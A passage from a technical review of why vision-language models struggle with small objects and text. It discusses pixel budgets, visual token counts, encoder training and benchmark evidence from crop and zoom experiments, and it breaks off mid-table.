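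LLaVA may also have had a problem specific to it. Fan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors inside several models to measure how much information about the object those vectors held. For LLaVA-1.5, a classifier named 44.2 per cent of objects correctly from the image encoder's output, but only 3.2 per cent after the projector had converted that output for the language model. For Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with its language model, the figure rose from 44.6 to 65.9 per cent. If LLaVA's projector loses so much information, a threshold measured on LLaVA is weak evidence about other models. Fan and colleagues compare their threshold to human visual acuity, but acuity depends on the angle an object covers in the eye, not on its share of the scene.

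Even when two researchers measure the same curve, they can report different thresholds. Vohra and Xu fitted an S-shaped curve to their results on printed codes. In its simplest form, the share of codes that a model reads correctly at text height *h* is

*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + (*h*₅₀ / *h*)^*b*),

where *h*₅₀ is the height at which it reads half of them and *b* sets how steep the curve is. Solving for 90 per cent gives *h* = *h*₅₀ × 9^(1/*b*). In an invented example with *h*₅₀ = 7 pixels and *b* = 4, the model reads about 10 per cent of the codes at 4 pixels, half at 7 and 90 per cent at 12. A researcher could call any of these heights the threshold. Vohra and Xu use the 50 per cent point, which will always lie below the point where the curve levels off at the top.

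The 96-target experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that the counting and ordering errors that persisted in FineSightBench above 12 pixels come from how much a model has to find and report at once. A lack of sharpness is an unlikely cause, because a 48-pixel target has 16 times the area of a 12-pixel one, which should have made such errors rare. Their results also suggest that this weakness varies greatly between models, so any single conclusion about "counting" in vision-language models would soon need revising.

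V2R-Bench also gives each of its 21 models a robustness score, but a model can score high by failing at every size. Part of the score is consistency, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the variations. A model that scores 80 per cent at half of the sizes and 20 per cent at the rest has a consistency of 0.7, while one that scores 10 per cent at half and 0 per cent at the rest has a consistency of 0.95. The full score also includes how similar the model's answers are to one another and a language model's rating of them, but a model that is usually wrong can still score high. Phi-3.5-Vision named 7.9 per cent of objects correctly when their scale varied and received 100 out of 100 for robustness to scale. GPT-4o named 31.9 per cent and received 98.7.

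The differences between models in V2R-Bench may be unreliable. InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B, two unrelated models, have identical accuracies to one decimal place in all eight conditions. Independent measurements are unlikely to match so exactly, so one row of the table may be a copying error. The scale curve for LLaVA does not depend on that table.

### Low resolution across the whole image

A cheap or distant camera makes the whole image coarse, whereas in the experiments on size most of the image stays sharp. The benchmark *LR0.FM* (2025) tests zero-shot classification by models such as CLIP on very low-resolution images. Such images come from real cameras, but some engineers also lower the resolution deliberately to save computing power. Super-resolution software, which tries to restore missing detail, often helps little because many methods suit only one kind of picture or need an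 input of at least 64 by 64 pixels.

For a contrastive model with a fixed input size, shrinking the whole picture isolates the effect of sampling rate. If the encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, software first enlarges a 32-by-32 picture sevenfold in each dimension. The object then covers the same patches as in the sharp original, but with less detail. Accuracy depends heavily on the labels. A blurred photograph of a bird may still match "bird" better than "lorry" when it no longer matches "egret" better than "heron". Two datasets can therefore give very different accuracy curves for the same model over the same resolutions, and neither curve shows the model's true limit.

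RC-Bench, the benchmark in *Native Visual Understanding* (2025), tests models that write answers on images of different resolutions. It has 1,750 images, spread evenly over seven levels of resolution and five classes of aspect ratio, from tall to wide, and most questions require reading text. The even spread prevents a few ordinary image sizes from dominating the average, a common fault in benchmarks. But it leaves only about 250 images per resolution level, so an accuracy of 50 per cent could be off by 6 points either way through sampling alone. If the aspect ratios are also spread evenly within each level, a combination such as "very small and very wide" has only 50 images, and the margin grows to about 14 points.

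The images at each level of RC-Bench also come partly from different sources. To fill the rarer categories, its creators resized some images and added blank borders to others. Shrinking an image makes its text coarser, while adding a border keeps the text sharp but reduces its share of the image. A fall in accuracy between two levels could come from either of these effects, or from harder text. Li and colleagues also point out that RC-Bench measures performance at different pixel densities but doesn't measure how small an object a model can recognise.

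### Why a threshold in pixels needs a canvas

Vohra and Xu tested how the size of the whole image affects the smallest text a model can read. They printed their five-character codes on plain grey canvases of 1,024 by 768, 2,048 by 1,536, 4,096 by 3,072 and 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. Capital letters were 4 to 128 pixels tall, and a thick red ring marked the code so the model did not have to search for it. They used 20 codes for each combination of canvas and text size, and the model had to get all five characters right.

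The table gives the height at which two Claude models read half of the codes. Vohra and Xu measured the heights in the file. The heights in the received image are calculated by shrinking those measurements by the same factor as Claude's size rules shrink each canvas.

| Canvas width | Width Claude receives | Haiku 5.5, in the file | Haiku 5.5, received | Sonnet 5.5, in the file | Sonnet 5.5, received |
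|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 4,096 | about 2,212 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 8,000 | about 2,212 | 14.4 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 3.3 |

Haiku's threshold triples from the smallest canvas to the largest when text size is measured in the file, but stays between 4 and 5 pixels when it is measured in the image that reaches the model. Sonnet's threshold varies more, perhaps partly because its accuracy often jumped from near 0% to near 100% between two neighbouring text sizes, which makes the exact halfway point uncertain.

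Vohra and Xu also tested this explanation directly. Older Claude models had a smaller pixel budget, and on the two largest canvases the current budget keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side. If shrinking alone set the limit, text would have to be 1.74 times taller under the older budget. The measured ratio on the 8,000-pixel canvas was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4,096-pixel canvas it was about 1.55 for both, so shrinking explains most of the change there but perhaps not all.

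A model's threshold can depend on its settings. At OpenAI's default setting, which keeps images at full size, GPT-6.1 Sol's readable height stayed between 4 and 6 pixels on the three smaller canvases, and the service rejected the largest. At the "high" setting, which shrinks large images to 2,500 patches, the readable height grew from 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas to 15.7 on the largest.

Shrinking the image does not explain every rise in the threshold. The open model Qwen3.8-27B received the three smaller canvases unshrunk, yet its threshold rose from 5.4 to 6.2 and then to 9.0 pixels as the canvas grew. The letters were equally sharp each time, and only the empty grey area around them changed. Vohra and Xu do not establish the cause, but the result means that a pixel threshold needs to be reported with the canvas size, even for a model that never shrinks the image.

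The 12-pixel figure that Li and colleagues report therefore applies to a 448-pixel canvas. If an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel drawing goes to Claude whole, software shrinks it by a factor of 3.6, so a letter must be about 43 pixels tall in the file to be 12 pixels tall after shrinking. A model that takes only 224 pixels a side would shrink the 448-pixel canvas by half, and a 12-pixel letter on it would become 6 pixels tall.

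Shi and colleagues measure size in visual tokens instead. A target *m* pixels wide in the file spans *S* = *ms*/*t* tokens, where *s* is the factor by which the software scales the image and *t* is the width of a token in pixels. A symbol 74 pixels wide in one very large architectural drawing shrank to about 13 pixels, or 0.40 of a 32-pixel token. *S* accounts for the canvas size and the pixel budget, so it allows fairer comparisons than pixels in the file.

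No single value of *S* serves as a threshold for all models. On controlled images with eight targets and eight distractors, recall rose gradually with *S*, and the target size at which a model located half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 tokens to 1.28. With 32-pixel tokens, that range runs from less than 10 pixels wide to 41. The threshold also changes between releases. Gemini 3.8 needed targets of 0.76 tokens to reach 90 per cent in both recall and precision, while Gemini 4, which receives the same number of tokens per image, needed 0.29.

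## Why are small objects hard for image encoders?

A road sign might measure 60 by 60 pixels in a phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels. A person viewing the photograph at full size can easily make out the sign, although it covers only 0.03 per cent of the picture. A model may receive far fewer pixels of the sign if software shrinks the photograph first.

### How many tokens a small object gets

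A model with a fixed input size might shrink the photograph until its long side is 336 pixels, a twelfth of the original. The sign then measures 5 by 5 pixels, each of which replaces about 144 pixels in the original. If patches are 14 pixels a side, the sign covers about 13% of a patch, so the patch's vector has to represent mostly background.

Newer models keep more detail. With a budget of one million pixels and visual tokens 28 pixels wide, the sign is about 17 pixels wide and covers 0.4 of a token. Under the limits of recent Claude models, it would be 33 pixels wide and cover 1.4 tokens. At native resolution, the photograph fills 144 by 108 tokens, 15,552 in all, and the sign covers about 4.6 of them.

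Any lettering on the sign disappears before the sign does. A letter 10 pixels tall in the file shrinks to less than 1 pixel at the fixed size and to about 3 pixels under the million-pixel budget. In Vohra and Xu's tests, both Claude models read fewer than half of the printed codes at that height. A model with the million-pixel budget might therefore recognise the sign but be unable to read it.

In general, an object *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels tall covers

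*n* = *whs*² / *t*²

tokens, where *t* is the token width and *s* the scaling factor, as in Shi and colleagues' formula for an object's width. For an image of *W* by *H* pixels that exceeds the limit, *s* = *L* / max(*W*, *H*) if the model limits the long side to *L* pixels, and *s* = √(*B* / *WH*) if it has a budget of *B* pixels. An image within the limit usually keeps its size, so *s* = 1.

Putting the budget into the formula gives

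*n* = (*wh* / *WH*) × (*B* / *t*²),

which is the object's relative size multiplied by the number of tokens for the whole picture. Once a photograph exceeds the budget, a camera with more megapixels doesn't give the sign any more tokens, but a longer lens does. Below the budget, *n* = *wh* / *t*², and only absolute size matters. This is why neither of the two common ways of defining a small object predicts difficulty for every model.

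### Fixed inputs, tiles and dynamic resolution

The obvious remedy is to give the model more of the picture, which designers have done in different ways. The table shows how each design handles the photograph of the sign. The last column compares the computation the language model uses in each design, assuming 100 text tokens and setting the fixed design to 1. It follows *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the computation for a prompt as roughly twice the language model's number of parameters times the total number of visual and text tokens.

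| Design | Picture as received | Visual tokens | Sign's width in pixels | Tokens covered by the sign | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, long side 336 | 336 × 252 | 576 with padding | 5 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Dynamic, one million pixels | about 1,155 × 866 | about 1,275 | 17 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Twelve tiles and a thumbnail | 1,792 × 1,344 | 3,328 | 27 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Dynamic, native resolution | 4,032 × 3,024 | 15,552 | 60 | 4.6 | 23 |

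A fixed input size keeps compute low and predictable, and it lets engineers process many images together. The InternVL models use tiles instead. Software chooses a grid of at most 12 tiles that matches the shape of the picture, resizes the picture to fit the grid, and cuts it into squares 448 pixels on a side. Each square becomes 256 tokens. The encoder handles each tile separately, so an object on a border is split between tiles. InternVL3 therefore also receives a thumbnail of the whole picture, as Ge and colleagues note, but the sign covers less than a tenth of a token in the thumbnail.

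The choice of grid depends mainly on the picture's shape and hardly at all on its size. A 400 by 300 copy of the photograph also fits a grid of four by three tiles, so software enlarges it to 1,792 by 1,344 and the model receives the same 3,328 tokens. The sign is still 27 pixels wide, but those pixels now come from only 6 in the copy, so the token count is a poor guide to how much detail such a model received. Zhao, Dang and colleagues found that raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70.2 per cent of questions.

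The Qwen-VL models resize the whole picture to a target number of pixels, so the token count rises and falls with resolution. Over the same range of image sizes, the count grew 34- to 88-fold, but nearly all the extra tokens go to the background. At native resolution, the language model processes more than 15,000 tokens, of which fewer than 5 show the sign.

The table leaves out the encoder's own computation, which can grow even faster. At native resolution, the photograph consists of 62,208 patches before Qwen-VL merges them, 108 times as many as in the fixed design. An encoder that compared every patch with every other would make 11,664 times as many comparisons. Qwen's encoder avoids most of these comparisons by using limited windows.

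### What captions teach an encoder

More pixels help only if the encoder has learned to preserve the detail they add. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours consists of 588 numbers, and many encoders turn it into a vector of 1,000 numbers or more, which has enough room for fine detail. Whether that detail remains after dozens of layers depends on what the encoder learned to preserve during training.

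CLIP and its successors learn from pictures with captions. The encoder turns each picture into one vector, and training adjusts the encoder so that this vector matches the picture's own caption better than the other captions in the batch. If a photograph is captioned "a man walking his dog in a park", representing the road sign behind the man brings no benefit in training, because the caption doesn't mention it.

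A longer caption may not help much either. In SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP, a matching pair with score *z* adds −ln(1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)) to the loss, which training tries to reduce. This is 0.69 at *z* = 0 and 0.0003 at *z* = 8. If the man, the dog and the park already raise the score to 8, recognising the sign would reduce the loss by only 0.0002 even if it raised the score to 9. Recognising the sign would help more if the batch held a second picture of a man and dog without a sign, but matches rarely depend on such small details.

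The loss also depends on a summary of the whole image, while a multimodal language model reads the individual patch vectors. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out this mismatch in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and report that about 40 per cent of the visual tokens in the models they studied carried no information specific to the image. Removing these tokens did not lower average scores. This doesn't prove that they can be removed safely when objects are small, because a benchmark average would barely change if a model lost the one token that contained a distant sign.

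The same researchers squeezed objects and text into a single patch and found that one token could hold an object's identity, colour and shape, or the characters of a text. An object doesn't need many tokens to be recognisable, at least when it has a token to itself. At the fixed input size, however, the sign shares its patch with nearly seven times as many background pixels.

According to *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026), encoders aligned with language are good at matching whole pictures to texts but worse at outlining or detecting objects, which requires good patch vectors. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that multimodal language models usually don't improve when given additional vectors from DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions and might be expected to fill this gap. Good patch vectors may be of little use to a language model that hasn't learned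 to read them.

In *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?*, Gou, Felemban and colleagues (2024) tested how much detail a language model could recover from CLIP's vectors. They trained MiniGPT-v2 to report the colour of a pixel at a given position, then rebuilt the picture by asking it for the colour at every position. With CLIP's encoder left unchanged, they got a blurry outline. When they trained the encoder as well, the average error on ten example pictures fell from 24.56 to 6.67. The target pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels, so the unchanged encoder did not pass on even fairly coarse colour information in a form the language model could learn to use.

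### Training on descriptions of regions

If training on whole-image captions is the cause, an encoder that learns from descriptions of individual regions should do better on details. In *FineViT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an encoder in three stages. The encoder first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. It then learned to match 1.56 billion images with detailed captions written by other models. Finally, it trained together with a language model on more than 450 million regions. The tasks were to describe or read what was inside a box and to find the box that fitted a description.

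The researchers compared FineViT with SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 encoder, by attaching each to the same language models. Their "general" tests cover broad questions and reasoning, and their "local" tests cover reading, charts, counting and locating objects.

| Language model | General, FineViT | General, SigLIP 2 | Local, FineViT | Local, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.78 | 50.93 | 70.07 | 58.76 |
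| Qwen3-8B | 59.78 | 60.30 | 73.49 | 67.15 |

The advantage appears almost entirely in the local group, as the explanation predicts. It is also smaller with the larger language model, which may compensate for some of SigLIP 2's weaknesses. But the two encoders differ in architecture, training data and training resolution, so we can't attribute all of the advantage to region descriptions. The local tasks also provide little evidence about the effect of size, because many involve documents full of text, and objects in the location tests often fill much of the picture.

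Comparing FineViT with itself after each stage is more informative. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate the object that a phrase describes, CountBenchQA tests whether it can count objects, and DocVQA tests whether it can answer questions about scanned documents.

| | After filling in hidden parts | After matching captions | After region training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 77.93 | 72.93 | 83.70 |
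| CountBenchQA | 56.47 | 72.07 | 90.76 |
| DocVQA | 64.26 | 79.85 | 85.33 |

Training the encoder to match images with captions made it 5 points worse at locating objects. The captions were long and detailed, so they probably weren't the cause. The loss function is a more likely cause, because a single summary of an image can be accurate without recording where everything is. But reading and counting improved in the same stage, so training on whole images doesn't destroy detail in general.

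The final stage improved all three, but it changed several things at once. The maximum resolution rose from 448 to about 1,000 pixels a side, and the encoder began training with a language model. The training also included finding the box for a description, which is much the same task as RefCOCO. To isolate the effect of region descriptions, the researchers would have to repeat this stage at the same resolution with descriptions of whole images only.

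Region descriptions also miss some objects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues took nouns from the caption of each whole image, used a detector to find the matching objects, and dropped boxes in which the detector had low confidence. Objects that the caption left out never became training examples, and tiny or blurred objects were more likely to be dropped.

### Scores for objects of different sizes

The Multi-Level Existence Bench sorts objects by their share of the picture, which might seem to offer a more direct test. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, built it from 1,861 images with outlines of the objects in them. Each question asks which of four things is visible. These are the scores for four models from 2024 and 2025:

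| Model | Up to 30% of the image | 30–60% | 60–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.63 | 90.69 | 86.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.72 | 85.10 | 87.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.88 | 80.66 | 80.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61.20 | 76.36 | 59.86 |

All four models did 15 to 22 points worse on the smallest group than on the middle one. The smallest group has 732 questions, so sampling error alone can't explain these gaps. But this group includes objects that are a thousand times larger, relative to the picture, than the road sign. Even in a model with only 576 tokens, an object that fills 30 per cent of the picture covers about 170 of them, so a shortage of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

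The caption explanation fits the difference in results between small and medium objects, because captions tend to mention whatever dominates a picture. It doesn't obviously explain why Claude Opus 4 did worst on the largest objects. The benchmark's large "objects" include grass, which people might also leave out of a caption, so the size groups may differ as much in the kinds of things they contain as in size.

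Han, Tong and colleagues also found that the text used to train a language model before it is connected to an image encoder can affect its accuracy on small objects. They trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on one kind of text such as law, food or computer code, and connected them all to the same type of image encoder. The model trained on general web pages scored highest. Its lead was clear on small and medium objects but smaller on large ones. The researchers hypothesize that this is because web text mentions a wider range of things, including minor details of a scene. The result indicates that accuracy on small objects does not depend only on the encoder.

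### Details that the encoder keeps but the model does not use

When a VLM misses a detail, researchers can test whether the encoder's output contains it by reading the vectors directly. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this for six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between pictures. Open VLMs did much worse than a direct readout of their own encoders, and often scored close to chance.

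Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that visual information deteriorates as it passes through the model, but they could read it at every layer about as accurately as from the encoder. The second was poor wording of the question, but training a few extra input vectors to serve as a better prompt helped only a little. The third was that the language model fails to use the information it receives. *Hidden in plain sight* favours this explanation because fine-tuning the language model improved the answers more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector did. That comparison isn't entirely fair, since a language model usually has many more parameters to adjust than either of the other two.

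The finding that information survives also doesn't hold for every model. In the V2R-Bench experiments, LLaVA-1.5 lost most of the information about objects at the projector. A model can evidently lose a detail at more than one point, and the point may differ between models.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *VLMs Need Words* that a language model might ignore visible detail because it turns what it sees into words and then compares the words. To test this, they marked a point on an object in one picture and asked the model which of four marked points in a second picture matched it. Some points, such as a bicycle's pedal, had common names, while others, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame, did not. The researchers also used familiar shapes and random squiggles. As a comparison, they ignored the model's written answer and chose the option whose internal vectors were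 most similar to those of the marked item. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The model's written reasoning came within about 3 points of what its vectors allowed when the parts had names, but fell almost 14 points short when they didn't. Reasoning in words made the model much worse at matching squiggles, apparently because it invented descriptions that did not fit them. Accuracy improved when Shahgir and colleagues taught models arbitrary names for new shapes. Training the models directly on the matching task helped more, with less reliance on names, so the weakness is not built into the architecture.

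The internal-vector scores somewhat overstate the encoder's ability. The researchers reported the best layer for each model, and the method used the exact location of every point, whereas the model had to find the labels in the picture first. But these choices are unlikely to explain a 29-point gap on squiggles. One of the six models tested on object parts, InternVL3.5-2B, showed the opposite pattern, with a larger shortfall on named parts.

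The results apply only to small objects whose details reach the encoder. The squiggles' details did, because they were clear and large enough to distinguish. A letter that shrinks to less than 1 pixel doesn't reach the encoder, and improving the language model can't recover it. The 17-pixel road sign and the purple object from Ge and colleagues are more likely to be cases where the detail was encoded but not used.

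Liu et al. (2026) provide further support in *Seeing but Not Believing*. They used a model's attention, which shows where its deeper layers draw information from, to highlight the relevant part of the image. This improved accuracy across four model families without further training, so the models had located useful evidence but underused it.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about the language model, which they state in their title, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*. They studied three VLMs with CLIP encoders and interfered with the exchange of information between visual tokens. They found that CLIP's vectors already contained information about meaning that the language model could read. This is compatible with the failures above if language models are good at identifying weakly represented things but poor at comparing visual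 details that have no name.

### What a larger language model leaves in place

If the language model wastes visual information, a larger one might waste less. Shahgir and colleagues' results point that way. Between the 2-billion and 8-billion versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on named parts rose from 36.6 to 53.8 per cent for immediate answers, while the score from internal vectors stayed at about 69. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* examines the question on a larger scale, with 26 InternVL and Qwen-VL models and four benchmarks of high-resolution images, including V\*Bench and HR-Bench. Zhao, Dang and colleagues fitted the share of wrong answers with

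error = *e*∞ + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *R*^*β*,

where *N* is the size of the language model and *R* is the number of visual tokens. The term *e*∞ is the error that would remain if both grew without limit.

For the Qwen-VL models, the median *β* was 0.17, so halving the part of the error that depends on tokens would take about 59 times as many tokens. Encoding the photograph of the sign at native resolution instead of one million pixels multiplies the tokens by 12, which would remove only about a third of that part of the error. For InternVL, the number of tokens varied too little to give a reliable *β*.

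The researchers conclude that both families benefit similarly from larger language models, but their figures make this doubtful. The median *α* was 0.59 for Qwen-VL and 0.19 for InternVL, so halving the part of the error that depends on model size would take a language model about 3 times as large for Qwen-VL and 38 times as large for InternVL. Larger models in a series often have different encoders too, so some of the gain may not come from the language model.

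The study followed each question through every model size and image size in a series, and 30.7 per cent of the resulting records had an average accuracy below 20 per cent. It concludes that about a third of questions stay wrong at every scale, but a question can meet this condition and still be answered correctly at some scales. Qwen3-VL comes in four sizes, and the study used about six image sizes per benchmark, which makes roughly 24 attempts at each question. If only the two largest models answered correctly, and only at the two highest resolutions, the average would be 17 per cent. A question about a very small object that becomes recognisable at high resolution could easily fall into this group.

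Most of the group does seem resistant to scale, though. The probability that models gave to the correct option rose by an average of 0.014 from the quarter of runs that used the least compute to the quarter that used the most, compared with 0.239 for questions of medium difficulty. It rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1 per cent of the resistant cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8 per cent. An average below 20 per cent is also worse than guessing among four options, so on many of these questions the models must favour a particular wrong answer. A misleading option or a mistake in the answer key could cause that.

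The type of task accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in *e*∞, and the type of scene for 8 per cent. Reasoning about aerial scenes had the highest value, 0.78. Reading text and identifying objects mostly had values near zero, which suggests that larger models and more tokens can eventually overcome most failures to make out an object. The scale required may be very large, because *e*∞ describes the error at unlimited scale and the token part of the error shrinks slowly.

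## What does enlarging an object reveal about the cause of an error?

The egret that BLIP-2 could name only in a close-up comes from a 2023 preprint by Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*. They sorted the questions in TextVQA by how much of the photograph the answer's text covers. One version of BLIP-2 answered 36.81 per cent of questions correctly when the text was large and 19.91 per cent when it was small. Adding a crop around the text raised the scores to 38.84 and 32.06 per cent, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 7.

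In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models with new size groups, in which "small" text covers less than 0.5 per cent of the photograph and "large" text at least 5 per cent. They used the dataset's labels to locate the text, cut out the smallest square that contained it, and enlarged the square to the model's input size. They then gave the model this crop alongside the whole photograph.

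| Model | Small, no crop | Small, with crop | Medium, no crop | Medium, with crop | Large, no crop | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 | 55.76 | 19.57 | 52.02 | 36.32 | 45.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79 | 69.60 | 30.58 | 61.56 | 45.30 | 53.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 | 69.95 | 47.74 | 65.36 | 50.65 | 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 | 70.35 | 65.09 | 75.49 | 68.60 | 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 | 75.63 | 72.81 | 81.32 | 69.17 | 71.72 |

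Every model gained in every group, and every model gained least on large text.

### From correlation to cause

The columns without a crop show only that accuracy is correlated with text size, and photographs of small and large text may also differ in clutter, lighting and the kind of question people ask. The crop rules out these explanations because each question has the same photograph and wording with and without it. Any rise in the score must therefore come from something the crop changed.

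The crops also show that the correlation understates the effect of text size. For BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, the small group became the easiest once the text was enlarged. The questions about small text were apparently easier in other respects, which hid part of the effect of size. GPT-4o is the clearest case. Without crops, it scored only 3 points lower on small text than on large, a gap that could be noise, but cropping raised its score on small text by 10 points.

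"Size" describes the cause only loosely, though, because the crop changes several things at once. It gives the text more visual tokens and may restore pixels that software discarded. It also shows the model which piece of text the question is about, which matters more in photographs full of other writing. The researchers didn't test crops of irrelevant regions for comparison. A second image alone can't easily explain why the same model gained 44 points on small text and 9 on large text, but the experiment doesn't separate the other explanations.

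### Failing to find the text and failing to read it

A model could miss a small sign because it never located it or because it located the sign but could not read it. Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by measuring how much attention the model gave to each part of the image from the position where it begins its answer.

Some parts of an image attract attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the measurement with an instruction to write a general description and divided the first result by the second. They then divided the total inside the correct box by the average total over all boxes of the same size, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the correct place received no more attention than average. The average ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four open models, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The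 researchers conclude that the models can find small text but cannot read it.

This conclusion is too strong. The average can be above 1 even if the model attended to the wrong place on many questions. A model that attends to writing in general, rather than to the relevant sign, would also score above 1 because most boxes contain no writing.

A more practical test is to crop the image where the model's attention is strongest. On TextVQA, the better of two attention-based methods raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.80 to 56.06 per cent. Cropping at the labelled position raised it to about 64 per cent, averaged over the three size groups. Attention therefore located the text well enough to recover about half of the gain from labelled crops.

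Choosing a crop from attention worked less well on the much larger photographs of V\*Bench. LLaVA-1.5 scored 42.41 per cent without crops and 47.64 with a crop chosen from the attention over the whole, shrunken image. When the researchers divided each photograph into blocks and measured attention in each block separately before choosing the crop, the score was 62.30. Evidently the model often couldn't locate the target in the shrunken photograph, so when an image is large enough, errors come from failing to find the target as well as from failing to read it.

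### Four explanations for a successful zoom

A zoom crops a region of the image and gives it to the model again with more visual tokens. Ge and colleagues describe four explanations of why this helps. The explanations are easiest to compare using their example of a purple bag, whose colour Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong until they enlarged it.

A model may misidentify a small object because software removed the necessary detail when it shrank the photograph. In that case, only taking more pixels from the original file can help. The error may also occur because the pixels reached the encoder but there were too few visual tokens to represent them. Enlarging the same pixels should then correct it.

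A third possibility is that the rest of the scene interfered. Hiding the background should then correct the error without enlarging the bag. Finally, the language model may not have used colour information that the visual tokens already contained, much as Fu and colleagues found in other visual tasks. The model should then answer correctly when it receives the same tokens again, without the image being re-encoded.

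These explanations call for different fixes. A larger pixel budget can supply missing pixels, but if the language model isn't using the tokens it already receives, extra resolution won't help and the language model itself has to change. Ordinary zooming doesn't show which cause is responsible because it removes background, adds tokens and often adds pixels all at once.

### One first answer and eight second looks

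Ge and colleagues separated these changes by keeping the model's first view of the photograph fixed and varying only what it received afterwards. For the bag, the first view had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the source file, or about a quarter as many along each side. The bag and a margin around it occupied two by two visual tokens, or 56 by 56 pixels.

The researchers first gave the model those four tokens again, unchanged, and the answer was still wrong. Cropping the 56-pixel square and encoding it again at the same size also failed. They then enlarged the square to 448 by 448 pixels, so that the same blurred purple patch filled 256 tokens, and the model answered "purple". A crop of the same dimensions from the source file also worked, but the model had already answered correctly without the new pixels.

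Other failures had other causes. Cropping the received pixels, without enlarging them, was enough to correct the model's answer to a question about a dog. In a photograph of a spider on a sail, the model called the spider a bird at every stage until it received pixels from the source file.

The full study applied eight such second looks to three open models, using questions from V\*Bench, TextVQA and ZoomBench, a set of fine-grained questions about photographs. For each second look, the researchers also ran a "sham", which was the same operation on a random region of the same size, placed away from the target where possible. A second look counted as a fix only if the model gave the right answer and assigned it more probability than all the alternatives together. The study covers 2,753 "rescued" failures, which are questions that the model first answered wrongly and that were fixed by a crop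 from the source file but not by the sham.

The table gives the percentage of rescued failures that each second look fixed on V\*Bench and ZoomBench, with the sham's percentage in brackets. It includes only cases where the first view had at least a twofold loss of pixels.

| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, plus the target's existing tokens again | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
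| Only the target's existing tokens, in new positions | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| Only the target's existing tokens, in their original positions | 14 (6) | 21 (15) | 27 (16) |
| Whole image with the background masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| Whole image, plus a crop of the received pixels at the same size | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| Whole image, plus a crop from the source file shrunk to that size | 20 (1) | 27 (4) | 22 (2) |
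| Whole image, plus an enlarged crop of the received pixels | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |
| Whole image, plus an equally large crop from the source file | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is 100 by definition, because a failure enters the study only if that crop fixes it.

Enlarging the received pixels fixed at least about two thirds of the failures, while enlarging a random part of the image fixed almost none. The two same-size crops, one from the shrunken image and one from the source file, are nearly identical at 56 by 56 pixels and fixed nearly the same questions. The large gain appeared only when the crop was enlarged, so it came from the extra tokens.

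Without the shams, the masking results would greatly overstate how many errors the background causes. The masking sham leaves a random region visible and usually hides the target completely, yet it fixed 9 to 15 per cent of the failures. Some of these will be lucky guesses, especially on questions with two options, and others may reflect a language prior that a busy scene had outweighed. Masking the true background beat the sham by 15 to 23 points, so background causes some errors, but far fewer than a shortage of tokens does.

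### The answer depends on the pixel budget

The researchers repeated the tests at several pixel budgets. With 17-fold downsampling, which removed 94 per cent of the pixels, enlarging the pixels the model had received fixed 47 to 73 per cent of the rescued failures, depending on the model and benchmark, while the sham fixed 1 to 3 per cent. This surprising result is strong evidence against the view that a successful zoom proves that detail was missing.

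To find out how often new pixels were necessary, Ge and colleagues assigned each failure to the least demanding second look that corrected it and did better than its sham. The next table shows the share of failures assigned to each second look, averaged over the models. The values are rounded, and the TextVQA columns cover only the two Qwen models.

| Cheapest fix | V\*Bench, 17-fold | V\*Bench, 4-fold | ZoomBench, 17-fold | ZoomBench, 4-fold | TextVQA, 17-fold | TextVQA, 4-fold |
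|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tokens | 13% | 24% | 12% | 23% | 5% | 17% |
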